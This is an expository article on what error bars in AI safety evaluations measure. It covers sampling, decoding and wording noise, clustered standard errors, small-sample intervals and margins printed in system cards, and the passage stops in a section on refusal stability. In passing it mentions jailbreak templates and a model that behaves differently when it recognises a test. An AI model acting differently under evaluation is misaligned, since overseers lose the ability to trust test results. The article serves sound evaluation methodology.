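# What Error Bars on AI Safety Evaluations Quantify, and What They Leave Out

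## What an interval claims, and four sources of uncertainty

A safety evaluation tests how often an AI model does something harmful, or how much harm it could help someone do. The evaluator usually sends the model a list of requests, and a judge, either a person or another model, labels each answer as a failure or not. Developers publish the resulting failure rates when they release a model, and regulators have begun to rely on them. More and more of these rates come with a margin of error, written as "plus or minus" some amount or as a 95% interval.

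Consider an invented result: "2% harmful answers, plus or minus 1%". The margin could describe

- how far the 2% would move if the evaluator sent exactly the same prompts again,
- how far it would move if the evaluator wrote new requests of the same kind,
- how far it would move if people put the same requests in other words, or
- how far the rate among real users may lie from 2%.

A single set of test answers gives different margins of error for reruns, new requests and new wordings, and it can't be used to calculate one for real users.

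### Estimands, intervals and coverage

Statisticians call the exact quantity that an evaluator wants to know the *estimand*. Defining it fully requires specifying the population, which is all the prompts, settings and users that the average covers. "The model's harm rate" is not yet an estimand because it leaves the population unspecified. An observed rate depends on the model, the method of eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling protocol, as Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, so an evaluator can change the rate without changing the model.

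The same set of answers can be used to estimate two different quantities, or estimands. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the US standards institute NIST (2026) distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", the score on exactly the questions in a test, from "generalized accuracy", the score over a larger, hypothetical set of similar questions called the *superpopulation*. The test's questions are treated as a random sample from the superpopulation. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they include the uncertainty from that sampling. A difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant for benchmark accuracy but not for generalized accuracy.

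Repeating a study would give a slightly different estimate each time. The *standard error* is the estimated standard deviation of the estimate across such repetitions. A 95% *confidence interval* usually extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. *Coverage* is how often the intervals from a given procedure contain the estimand.

"1% to 3%, with 95% confidence" means that, over many valid studies, 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the quantity they target. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of lying between 1% and 3%, because this particular interval either contains the true rate or does not. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) includes that misreading in its list of 25 common errors. *Error bars in experimental biology* (Cumming, Fidler and Vaux, 2007) gives the example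 of twenty laboratories that run the same experiment. Eighteen of their intervals contain the true value and two miss it, and no laboratory can tell which group it is in. The chance that the result of a second, identical study lands inside the first study's interval is lower, at 83% under ideal conditions.

Greenland and colleagues note that an interval has its stated coverage only if every assumption behind the calculation holds, including the assumption about how the data arose. For AI evaluations, this condition matters more than the details of the definition. Coverage can fall short even in a controlled setting. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) tested nominal 95% intervals for 19 systems by repeatedly acquiring labels from a fixed pool. The estimates were unbiased, but the intervals covered the true value only 85% to 93% of the time.

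A 95% *credible interval* does support the reading that people want, which is that the range contains the estimand with 95% probability, given the prior and the statistical model. The analyst starts from a prior distribution, which gives a probability to each possible harm rate before the test, and updates it with the data. People often use the two names interchangeably. For example, the software package evalstats, presented in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), labels some credible intervals "confidence intervals" for simplicity. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, calls the distinction pedantic for most decisions, since the two kinds of interval tend to converge in large datasets. That is fair for large datasets, but the intervals can differ when harmful answers are few, as they often are. With four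 harmful answers in 200 independent answers, the usual formula for a confidence interval gives 0.1% to 3.9%, while a Bayesian calculation with a flat prior gives 0.8% to 5.0%. Most of that gap arises because the usual formula is symmetric and fits badly near zero, but a reader still needs to know which method the evaluator used.

Many evaluators compute intervals with the *bootstrap*. They treat their sample as the population, redraw from it with replacement many times, recompute the result each time, and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) measured how strongly a model's internal activity separated 16 pairs of contrasting prompts, then redrew the pairs 1,000 times. Of the 42 intervals it computed across models and concepts, 26 included the pass threshold. It did not rerun the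 models, so these intervals reflect only the choice of prompt pairs.

On a chart, a bar that extends one standard error each way looks just like a 95% interval but is half as long. In large samples it captures the true value about 68% of the time, and *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* puts the figure at 58% for three data points. Arawjo found that AI companies mostly plot one standard error, often without a label. The only report Arawjo found with 95% bars was from METR, which measures what AI systems can do. To approximate a 95% interval, Cumming and colleagues advise readers to double a standard-error bar based on ten or more independent results and to multiply it by four if it is based on three. If the "plus or minus 1%" of the invented result were a standard error, the 95% interval would run from roughly 0% to 4%. Two 95% intervals can also overlap when the difference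 between the estimates is statistically significant. Greenland and colleagues give the example of 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84, where P = 0.03 for the difference.

### Four sources of uncertainty

*Sampling noise* arises because the evaluator tested only some of the requests that the test could have contained. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers 100 true-or-false questions and would give the same answers every time. If the model would answer half of all such questions correctly, its score varies from one set of 100 to the next with a standard deviation of five questions, so a two-question lead by another model is only weak evidence that the other model is better. Evaluators would have to draw new sets of requests to observe this noise directly, so in practice they estimate it from how much scores vary across the requests they have.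 Halving the standard error takes four times as many requests.

*Decoding noise* is the variation in a model's answers to one identical prompt. A language model normally picks each word, or piece of a word, at random from a list of weighted options, and *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* also lists hardware effects as a cause of variation between runs. Evaluators can measure decoding noise by repeating the prompt and reduce it by averaging over the repeats, but this doesn't reduce sampling noise. Cumming and colleagues describe the same mistake in biology, where a researcher who measures the tail of one mutant mouse twenty times still has a sample of one mutant, even if the measurements agree closely.

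A third source, *prompt-population uncertainty*, comes from the words around the request. The wordings, answer formats and system prompts (standing instructions that come before the user's message) in a test are a few of the many that people could use. To measure their effect, the evaluator has to draw new ones and sample more than one answer to each. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that with a single answer per wording, an analyst cannot separate the effect of the wording from decoding noise. Evaluators can shrink this uncertainty by adding wordings, but not by adding requests in one shared format. Nobody has a complete list of possible wordings to draw from at random, so evaluators write a handful of paraphrases and treat them as if they were a random sample.

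When the evaluator never varies a factor, the interval is especially unreliable in large tests. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows this with data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of AI answers. Messing had models judge the pairs and computed ordinary 95% intervals from one judge with one set of instructions. The target was the average over three judges and five versions of the instructions. Coverage was reasonable with 100 comparisons but fell to 78% with 2,000, because the interval had narrowed around one judge's results.

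That result also shows that judges add their own errors, which can affect every estimate in a test. In Messing's analysis of 141 answers from the safety benchmark AILuminate, differences between three judge models accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and their disagreements about particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the judges' instructions contributed less than 0.5%. In that setting, adding judges would improve the estimate more than adding paraphrases of the instructions.

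The *deployment gap* is the difference between a model's behaviour under test conditions and its behaviour in use. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that many safety tests measure proxies for a risk, since testers do not carry out biological attacks to measure the risk directly. Kaur names three conditions for inferring behaviour in use from test results: the sample must be large enough, the test inputs must represent the inputs in use, and good behaviour must extend beyond the particular prompts tested. A confidence interval bears only on the first condition. A model's behaviour can be better in use than in tests, because most users never send the kind of request that fills a safety test, or worse, because some attackers try harder than any tester.

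Measuring the gap between testing and use requires cases drawn from actual use. OpenAI, for example, has compared forecasts of misbehaviour with what happened after release. More testing of the same kind does not reduce the gap, but reweighting the results can correct for a difference in inputs if the evaluator knows what that difference is. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which the researchers sampled inputs by length and then corrected the results to match the target mix. Their upper bounds on the probability of unseen failures held in 98% of runs, above the nominal 95%. Before a launch, however, evaluators rarely know the mix of inputs to come, and reweighting inputs cannot correct for a model that behaves differently because it recognises a test.

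### One test, several intervals

Suppose the evaluator behind the invented 2% wrote 200 requests, put each one into five wordings of its own, and sampled ten answers per wording. That makes 10,000 answers, of which 200 were harmful. Score a harmful answer as 1 and a harmless one as 0. The variance of a single score is then 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196, and it splits into parts that add up. Let the parts be these:

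- 0.0040 between requests, because some requests draw harmful answers more often than others;
- 0.0040 between wordings of the same request;
- 0.0116 between answers to the same wording, which is decoding noise.

An analyst can estimate the parts one at a time, starting with decoding. The scatter among the ten answers to one wording gives the decoding part. The scatter among a request's five wording averages gives the wording part, once the analyst subtracts the decoding noise that remains in an average of ten answers (0.0116/10). The scatter among the 200 request averages gives the request part, once the analyst subtracts the remaining wording and decoding noise (0.0040/5 + 0.0116/50). *Brittlebench* (2026), a study of how rewording affects test scores, uses this nested design and shows that it matches a textbook analysis of variance.

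To get the variance of the overall 2%, divide each part by the number of separate draws behind it:

Variance of the average = 0.0040/200 + 0.0040/1,000 + 0.0116/10,000

An analyst who holds a factor fixed drops its term. The results, in percentage points, are as follows.

| Treated as drawn | Held fixed | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | Wordings, requests, test conditions | 0.11 | 2% ± 0.21 |
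| Answers and wordings | Requests, test conditions | 0.23 | 2% ± 0.45 |
| Answers, wordings and requests | Test conditions | 0.50 | 2% ± 0.98 |

Every row uses the same data, but the widest interval is more than four times as wide as the narrowest. A bootstrap would reproduce this difference. Resampling whole requests, each with its fifty answers, gives about ±1 point, while resampling answers within each wording gives about ±0.2. Treating all 10,000 answers as independent, a common shortcut, gives ±0.27, which matches none of the rows.

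Decoding noise makes up 59% of the variance of a single answer but less than 5% of the variance of the average, because it averages out over 10,000 draws. The choice of requests accounts for almost 80% of the variance of the average, because only 200 requests were drawn. If the evaluator took a hundred samples per wording instead of ten, the full interval would narrow only from ±0.98 to ±0.96. Doubling the number of requests would narrow it to ±0.70.

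In the example, wordings add little uncertainty to the average because every request has its own five. Evaluators often apply the same few system prompts to every request, however. Suppose the evaluator adds five shared system prompts, and that system prompts shift the overall harm rate with a standard deviation of one percentage point. This adds 0.0001 to the variance of a single answer, about half a percent of the total. But the evaluation samples only five system prompts, so they add 0.0001/5 = 0.00002 to the variance of the average, as much as all 200 requests do, and the interval grows to ±1.3 points. Even that is optimistic, because five system prompts give a poor estimate of how much the harm rate varies across system prompts. With only one, the evaluator could not estimate this variation from the data, and the published interval would omit it.

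Suppose the harm rate in real use is 5%. The interval from 1% to 3% does not contain it. With 20,000 requests instead of 200, the interval would shrink to about 2% ± 0.1 percentage points and still not contain it.

### Clark's fallacy and Cronbach's theory

Herbert Clark described the same problem in psychology in 1973 and called it the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells his thought experiment. Suppose people handle nouns and verbs equally well. One experimenter picks some nouns and verbs, tests many people on them and finds a significant advantage for nouns. Another picks different words and finds a significant advantage for verbs. Both results are real, but only for the words tested. Each experimenter treated the people as a random sample from a population and the words as fixed, then drew a conclusion about all nouns and verbs.

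In simulations, Forster and Dickinson (1976, *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*) found that tests which ignore one source of variation can, in extreme cases, produce at least ten times as many false positives as they should. A large sample from one source of variation doesn't make up for a small sample from another. Mitterer (2022, *A "names-as-fixed-effect fallacy" in studies of name-based racial discrimination*) raised this objection to a study that emailed more than 250,000 people but used only ten senders' names.

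Ball and colleagues applied the argument to language models by testing GPT-4, now an old model. GPT-4 correctly counted the mangoes in a list of ten fruits in 89.0% of 500 trials, which gives a conventional margin of error of ±2.7 points. When they moved the list to the front of the question, accuracy was 96.6%. They conclude that the conventional margin is only a lower bound on the real one whenever something other than the sampled lists also varies.

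Lee Cronbach and colleagues had meanwhile developed a general method for such cases, called generalizability theory. They introduced it in 1963 and published a book-length treatment in 1972. It grew out of educational and psychological testing, where a score depends on the pupil and also on the rater, the exam questions and the day. They called these conditions "facets". The analyst estimates how much variance each facet contributes, then projects how precise a different design would be, such as one with more raters and fewer questions. Messing's method for AI evaluations derives directly from this theory, and its facets include prompts and judge models.

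The method can also show that a test is too small to support a firm conclusion. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applies it to five models on four safety benchmarks, each under four scaffolds (the software that organises a model's work). The aim was to learn whether the models would keep their relative standing if the benchmark or scaffold changed. The estimated reliability was 0.251 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879.

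To interpret a published interval, a reader needs to know what the analyst redrew and what the analyst held fixed. Few publications state both outright, but *GYROval* (2026), a test of the cultural values that language models express, comes close. Its intervals come from 2,000 bootstrap draws that resample only the test's 225 short scenarios. The paper states the assumption that these scenarios represent a wider domain, and it identifies prompt wording as a major source of variation that similar evaluations usually don't measure.

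## The standard error on a benchmark score

Most error bars on AI test scores describe how much the score would change if the test had used other questions of the same kind. Much current practice follows the method set out in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024). Miller, who works at the AI developer Anthropic, took formulas from statistics and the social sciences and applied them to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule.

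### Miller's formula

Miller assumes that the *n* questions in a test are random draws from a superpopulation. The score on question *i* then has two parts:

s_i = x_i + ε_i

Here x_i is the model's average score on that question over endless repeats, and ε_i is the random deviation of the one answer that the evaluator happened to get. The estimand is the average of x over the whole superpopulation. The estimate is the plain average of the observed scores, and its standard error is

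SE = √(variance of the scores / n)

If every answer is right or wrong, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of right answers. A score of 90% on 400 questions has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 400), or 1.5 points, so the 95% interval is 90% ± 2.9 points.

The multiplier of 1.96 comes from the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent draws roughly follows a bell curve even if the single draws do not. Miller therefore considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated. Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework, has the standard error based on this theorem built in. The p(1 − p) shortcut works only for right-or-wrong scores. The Llama 3 technical report also used it for partial-credit scores, which according to Miller tends to make the intervals too wide.

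The variance of the scores is the variance of x (sampling noise) plus the average variance of ε (decoding noise). The scatter of scores across questions includes both, so an evaluator who collects one answer per question still gets a valid standard error.

### Questions that come in groups

The formula treats every question as a separate draw. In DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, 9,622 questions share 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage will probably get several of its questions wrong. Miller's remedy is the *clustered standard error*, where a cluster is a group of related questions:

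SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

The sum runs over all pairs of different questions in the same cluster and counts each pair in both orders, and s̄ is the average score. A pair adds to the variance if both scores lie above the average or both lie below it. If scores within a cluster are unrelated, the sum is close to zero and the formula reduces to the simple one. If they are identical, each cluster counts as a single observation. Miller applied both formulas to results from Anthropic's models:

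| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Simple SE | Clustered SE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H (reading comprehension) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM (school maths in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 0.86 | 1.62 |

Correcting for clustering triples the standard error on DROP. The variance is then about nine times as large, so the 9,622 questions give only about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. On RACE-H the correction hardly changes the standard error. An evaluator needs earlier data on how similar the scores within a cluster are to predict whether the correction will be large.

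Survey statisticians call the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance the *design effect*. For clusters of m questions, it is about 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the share of the variance that lies between clusters. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of clustering on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many variants of each maths problem from a template. Qiu kept the test at 100 problems and changed only the number of templates. The standard deviation of the score across draws was 2.7 points with 100 templates, and 9.2 points with ten templates and ten variants of each. The ordinary 95% interval stayed the same width, and its coverage fell from 99% to 51%.

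Clustered methods also fail when there are few clusters. A bootstrap that resampled whole templates reached 85% coverage with ten templates. Qiu drew 40-task tests from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories. Intervals from a bootstrap over repositories contained the full 500-task score 53% of the time when the tasks came from two repositories, and never when they came from one, because results from a single repository contain no information about how repositories differ.

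Qiu estimates ρ from earlier results and uses it to widen the ordinary interval. For the ten-template test, ρ was 0.74, so the design effect was 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.7 and the interval had to be √7.7 = 2.8 times as wide. This correction brought coverage to between 93% and 98% across the concentrated GSM-Symbolic tests. It worked less well for a score that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. Coverage for that score was only 76% with ten templates. Safety testers use similar scores when they count an attack as successful if any of several attempts gets through.

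Many safety tests produce clustered data. A tester who puts 50 harmful requests into each of four jailbreak templates (standard wrappers meant to defeat a model's safeguards) has 200 prompts but only four templates. Repeated trials of one prompt also form a cluster. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of how language models play strategic games, reports that intervals from a cluster bootstrap, which accounts for this structure, were a median of 4.1 times as wide as intervals that treated every trial as independent.

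### Comparing two models

To compare two models, Miller recommends giving both the same questions and analysing the difference question by question. If both models find the same questions hard, much of the luck in the choice of questions cancels out:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance is positive when the models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Suppose two models receive the same 200 harmful requests. Model A gives 12 harmful answers and model B gives 22, a difference of five percentage points. An analyst who has only these totals gets a 95% interval of 5 ± 5.4 points, which includes zero. If the analyst also knows that ten requests drew harmful answers from both models, two from A alone and 12 from B alone, the paired interval is 5 ± 3.6 points, which excludes zero. To make this possible, the developer needs to publish or share the results for each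 request, but doesn't need to run more tests.

Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions a comparison needs. In the worked example, the models' average scores on individual questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two models. Miller says pairing cuts the variance by a third here, but the formula above gives a half. The error also affects the number of questions needed to detect a three-point difference 80% of the time, which Miller gives as 969 but should be 727. With 198 questions and one answer to each, the smallest difference an evaluator could detect 80% of the time is about 13 points by either calculation.

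### A population that nobody sampled

Miller's formulas require randomly drawn questions, but few benchmark developers draw them that way. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling for any of their questions, and 7.0% used it for all of them. Another 12.3% consisted entirely of whatever data was easy to obtain. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

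If the questions were not drawn from a list, the superpopulation can only be the questions that the same process would have produced if it had continued, with the same writers, instructions and filters. The standard error describes how much scores would vary among tests from that process, but not how they would differ on tests from another process. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a maths competition whose writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple because calculators are banned. An interval based on AIME questions may well contain a model's average on further AIME questions, but it does not indicate how the model would score on problems with larger numbers, which language models found harder at the time.

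The way tasks are selected can change the average score. In Qiu's data, choosing repositories with equal probability, regardless of how many tasks each contained, lowered the average by 3 to 4 points compared with the full 500 tasks. In safety testing, a red team (people who try to make a model misbehave) may keep only the prompts that worked against an earlier model. The superpopulation then consists of such prompts, and the failure rate on them can differ greatly from the rate on harmful requests in general.

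The assumption of random draws is still useful. Readers usually want to generalise beyond the exact questions in a test, and an interval that ignores the choice of questions leaves out an error that is certainly present. But the evaluator should describe the process that stands in for the random draw. For programs that sort texts into categories, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) suggests a practical way to decide whether the assumption is needed. The collection from which the test texts came is the whole population if the program will never be applied to texts outside it, and a sample otherwise.

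### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

The same choice underlies the two estimands in NIST's report of February 2026, AI 800-3. In Miller's notation, benchmark accuracy is the average of x_i over the *n* questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is the average of x over the superpopulation. The plain average score estimates both, but its variance depends on which one is the target. If the evaluator collects K answers to each question, the variance is

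- for benchmark accuracy: average Var(ε) / (nK)
- for generalized accuracy: [Var(x) + average Var(ε)/K] / n

The usual standard error, calculated from the spread of scores across questions, estimates the generalized version. It is too large for benchmark accuracy because it includes Var(x), the variance due to some questions being harder than others. Those differences cause no uncertainty about a fixed test, since every rerun would contain the same questions. Wang gives the extreme example of a model that always gives the same answers to 100 true-or-false questions. If it gets 50 right, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 50%, yet the usual interval is 50% ± 10 percentage points.

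An evaluator who wants the narrower interval has to collect at least two answers to some of the questions. With only one right-or-wrong answer per question, the evaluator can't tell how much of the scatter would disappear in a rerun.

The choice of estimand can also determine whether one model's lead over another is statistically significant. With Miller's evenly spread scores, 200 questions, ten answers to each, and a correlation of 0.5 between the models, the paired 95% interval for the difference is ±2.5 points for benchmark accuracy and ±4.7 points for generalized accuracy. A model that leads by four points is therefore better on these 200 questions and would very probably stay ahead in a rerun, but the other model could lead on another 200 questions from the same source.

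For safety tests, benchmark accuracy is the right quantity to estimate if a developer wants to know whether an update changed a model's behaviour on a fixed list of requests. A claim such as "the model refuses 98% of requests for help with cyberattacks" also covers requests that aren't on the list, so it needs the wider interval, because the narrower one would overstate its precision.

### Mixed models

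NIST analysed results from 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in many languages). It compared averaging with *generalized linear mixed models* (GLMMs), which are common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation.

A GLMM predicts the probability of each answer from several effects that add up. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) gives a compact example, in which language models answered yes-or-no questions about 200 scientific papers:

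log-odds of a given answer = constant + effect of the language model + effect of the question + effect of the paper

The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). It is 0 at 50%, 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%. Adding effects on this scale keeps every predicted probability between 0 and 1. "Mixed" means that the analysis combines *fixed* and *random* effects. The effects of the language models and the questions are fixed, meaning the analyst estimates a separate number for each because those particular models and questions are of interest. The effect of the paper is random, meaning the analyst treats the 200 papers as draws from a bell curve and estimates the curve's width. In a benchmark analysis, the test questions take the place of the papers, and the bell curve describes the difficulty of questions in the superpopulation.

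This approach requires extra assumptions. One is that the difficulties follow a bell curve. That could fit a safety test badly if a model refuses most requests every time and complies with a few almost every time, because the difficulties then form two clumps. The formula above also assumes that a given paper shifts the log-odds by the same amount for every language model. The equivalent assumption in a safety test would fail if one developer had trained its model specifically against one type of request. Clusters need their own random effect, or the intervals will be too narrow for the reason Miller gives.

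Using real and simulated data, NIST found that well-specified GLMMs gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy to plain averages, with narrower intervals. GLMMs also provide some ways to check their assumptions. These advantages make them attractive for large tests with many AI models, but *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* notes that they are hard to fit to small samples. Safety researchers have begun to use GLMMs. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) fitted them to results on the safety benchmarks BBQ and SafetyBench, with a random effect for each prompt because the same prompts recurred across runs and test conditions.

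A GLMM can also separate variation between questions from variation between answers to the same question. The models in NIST's analysis averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. Compared with the logic task, the table task had more variation between questions and more consistent answers to each question. With the same number of questions and one answer to each, the usual interval would be about equally wide for both tasks. Repeated answers would narrow it more on the logic task than on the table task, where an evaluator would do better to spend the money on new questions.

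### Tests with few questions

The central limit theorem holds for large samples, but many tests are small. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) examined how the textbook interval, the estimate ± 1.96 standard errors, performs with 100 questions or fewer. They simulated tests so that they would know the true success rate. In the basic experiment, they drew 100 true rates uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and for each rate they generated 200 sets of results at each of four test sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They then counted how often each type of interval they were comparing contained the true rate.

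In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the textbook 95% interval contained the true score 92.5% of the time on tests with 100 independent questions, and less often on smaller tests. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%. These problems persisted in simulations of clustered questions and of comparisons between models.

The 2.5-point shortfall is an average over all true rates, and the textbook interval is least reliable near 0% and 100%, where safety results tend to lie. Anglin ran simulations at fixed success rates and found that, for high rates and fewer than 50 cases, coverage was often below 90% and sometimes 60% or lower. A safety test with 50 requests and a true failure rate of 2% illustrates the cause. The chance of observing no failures is 0.98^50, or 36%. When that happens, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to the single point 0%, which misses the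 true rate. Overall coverage is therefore about 64%. With 200 requests it rises only to about 91%, because the expected number of failures is still only four.

Three alternatives avoid this collapse. The *Wilson interval* contains every possible true rate θ for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors. It computes the standard error from θ, as √(θ(1 − θ)/n), rather than from the observed rate, so the interval still has width when the observed rate is zero. The *Clopper-Pearson interval* also checks every possible rate, but with exact binomial probabilities instead of a bell curve. Its coverage is never below 95%, which usually makes it wider than necessary. The *Bayesian interval* that Bowyer and colleagues recommend starts from a flat prior, which treats all rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After f failures and g passes, θ follows a Beta(1 + f, 1 + g) distribution,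 and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution.

Here are the 95% intervals for the failure rate in an invented test with 50 independent requests:

| Method | 2 failures in 50 (4%) | 0 failures in 50 (0%) |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | −1.4% to 9.4% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 1.1% to 13.5% | 0% to 7.1% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.5% to 13.7% | 0% to 7.1% |
| Bayesian, flat prior | 1.2% to 13.5% | 0.05% to 7.0% |

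With two failures, the textbook interval includes impossible negative rates, and its upper limit, the one that matters for safety, is about four percentage points too low. With a perfect score, the interval has no width. The other methods give similar results, and they show that a perfect score on 50 requests is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 7%. The "rule of three", a shortcut for a one-sided 95% bound, gives 3/50, or 6%. The Bayesian interval excludes a failure rate of exactly 0% only because it cuts off 2.5% of the probability at each end.

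Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson and Bayesian intervals, but their basic experiment favors the Bayesian one. It drew the true rates from the same flat distribution that the Bayesian calculation assumes, and a Bayesian interval has the right average coverage by construction if its prior matches the distribution of true rates. To address this, they repeated the simulations with true rates from other distributions and at fixed values. The mismatch made the Bayesian intervals too wide in small samples, but the problem shrank quickly as the samples grew. For a safety test, an interval that is somewhat too wide is better than one that is too narrow.

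Later simulations support the Wilson interval for a single score on right-or-wrong items. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges* recommends it for tests of 15 to 100 items and strongly advises against bootstrap intervals at that size. For paired comparisons of two models, it found that a simple adjusted formula by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues. Anglin finds the Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and Agresti-Coull intervals all reasonable. The Agresti-Coull interval adds two successes and two failures to the data and then applies the textbook formula.

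Safety tests are often small because expert time is expensive. Bowyer and colleagues note that benchmarks requiring specialised expertise tend to have tens to hundreds of items per task. Tests of whether a model could help with a biological or cyber attack need such expertise. Large tests also yield small samples when evaluators split them by category. A test with 1,000 requests in 20 categories of harm has 50 requests per category, and a perfect score on 50 requests is still consistent with a true failure rate of 7%.

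When a small test has clusters, the table above is too optimistic. Bowyer and colleagues found that Miller's clustered standard error also gave poor coverage in small samples, and that only a Bayesian model with explicit clusters did well. Anglin offers a simpler correction, which divides the number of items by the design effect, reduces it further to allow for the small number of clusters, and puts the result into the Wilson formula. In Anglin's simulations with 20 people who each wrote about 30 texts, a version of this correction for the Agresti-Coull interval gave 94.7% coverage.

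Suppose the 50 requests in the example came from ten scenarios with five requests each, and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, which leaves about 23 effective requests, and adjusting for having only ten scenarios reduces that to 17. For a perfect score, the upper end of the Wilson interval on the failure rate rises from 7% to 18%. The evaluator would have to take ρ from earlier tests, since 50 identical results can't show how much scenarios differ.

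## Refusal rates when the same request is repeated

A *system card* is a developer's document describing the tests it ran on a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports that 94.67% (± 0.73%) of responses to harmful requests were harmless. The requests cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. Anthropic does not state beside the table what the ± means or how many requests it used.

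### What the "plus or minus" means

A smaller test in the same card gives enough detail to show that the ±, at least in that test's table, is the half-width of a 95% interval. Anthropic sent the model 300 election-related requests that broke its usage policy and reports that 99.67% (± 0.66%) of responses passed, so one failed. One failure in 300 gives a standard error of 0.33 points, half the printed figure. An older model wrongly refused two of 300 innocent requests, reported as 0.67% (± 0.93%), and the standard error there is 0.47 points, again about half.

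The printed margin is also the textbook interval, with the faults described in the previous section. Adding the margin of 0.66 points to the score of 99.67% gives more than 100%. The Wilson interval for the failure rate runs from 0.06% to 1.9%, while the printed margin stops at 1.0%. Scores of exactly 0% or 100% have no margin, although a perfect score on 300 requests is compatible with a failure rate of up to 1.3%.

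A reader can calculate from each margin in the main table how many independent answers would produce it. The 94.67% (± 0.73%) for Fable 5.1 matches about 3,600 answers, and the 96.94% (± 0.21%) for the older Claude Fable 5, in the same column, matches about 26,000. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference. The ratio is close to seven, the number of languages, so perhaps one calculation counted each request once and the other counted every language version, but this is a guess. If the languages are translations of the same requests, they form clusters, and the margin for Fable 5 could be too narrow by a factor of up to √7, or about 2.6.

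Clustering is a bigger concern for the multi-turn tests, in which another model plays a user who pursues a harmful aim over several messages. On suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately in 60% (± 14%) of conversations, a margin consistent with 50 independent conversations. Anthropic ran each scenario ten times in its multi-turn tests of Claude Opus 4.6 earlier in 2026. If it did the same here, the 50 conversations came from five scenarios. If results within each scenario were modestly correlated (ρ = 0.3), the design effect would be 3.7 and the margin would grow to about ±27 points.

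Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks after the Fable card, describes slightly lower election-integrity results as "within the margin of error". That is little reassurance if the margins are wide. In the Fable card, margins on the multi-turn election test ranged from ±4 to ±6 points, which could hide a real decline of several points.

The intervals also don't account for changes to the test. In July, in its card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 scored 98.51% (± 0.14%) on harmful requests at claude.ai, its consumer service. In the September card, Anthropic reported 99.54% (± 0.07%) for the same model and attributed such changes to "routine evaluation updates". The failure rate had fallen by about two thirds, from 1.49% to 0.46%, and the two intervals are far from overlapping. The system prompt matters even more. Fable 5.1 failed on 5.33%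 of requests without one and on 0.47% with the claude.ai prompt.

### 876 requests, 20 answers each

In *The Instability of Safety* (first published in December 2025, revised in October 2026), Larsen measured how often a model's response to a harmful request changes when the request stays the same. The study depends on two settings, temperature and seed. The *temperature* determines how the software picks each next *token* (a word or piece of a word). At 1, it draws tokens in proportion to the probabilities the model gives them. Lower values favour the more likely tokens, and at 0 it always takes the most likely one (*greedy decoding*). The *seed* is a number that starts the random draws, so a new seed normally gives a new answer.

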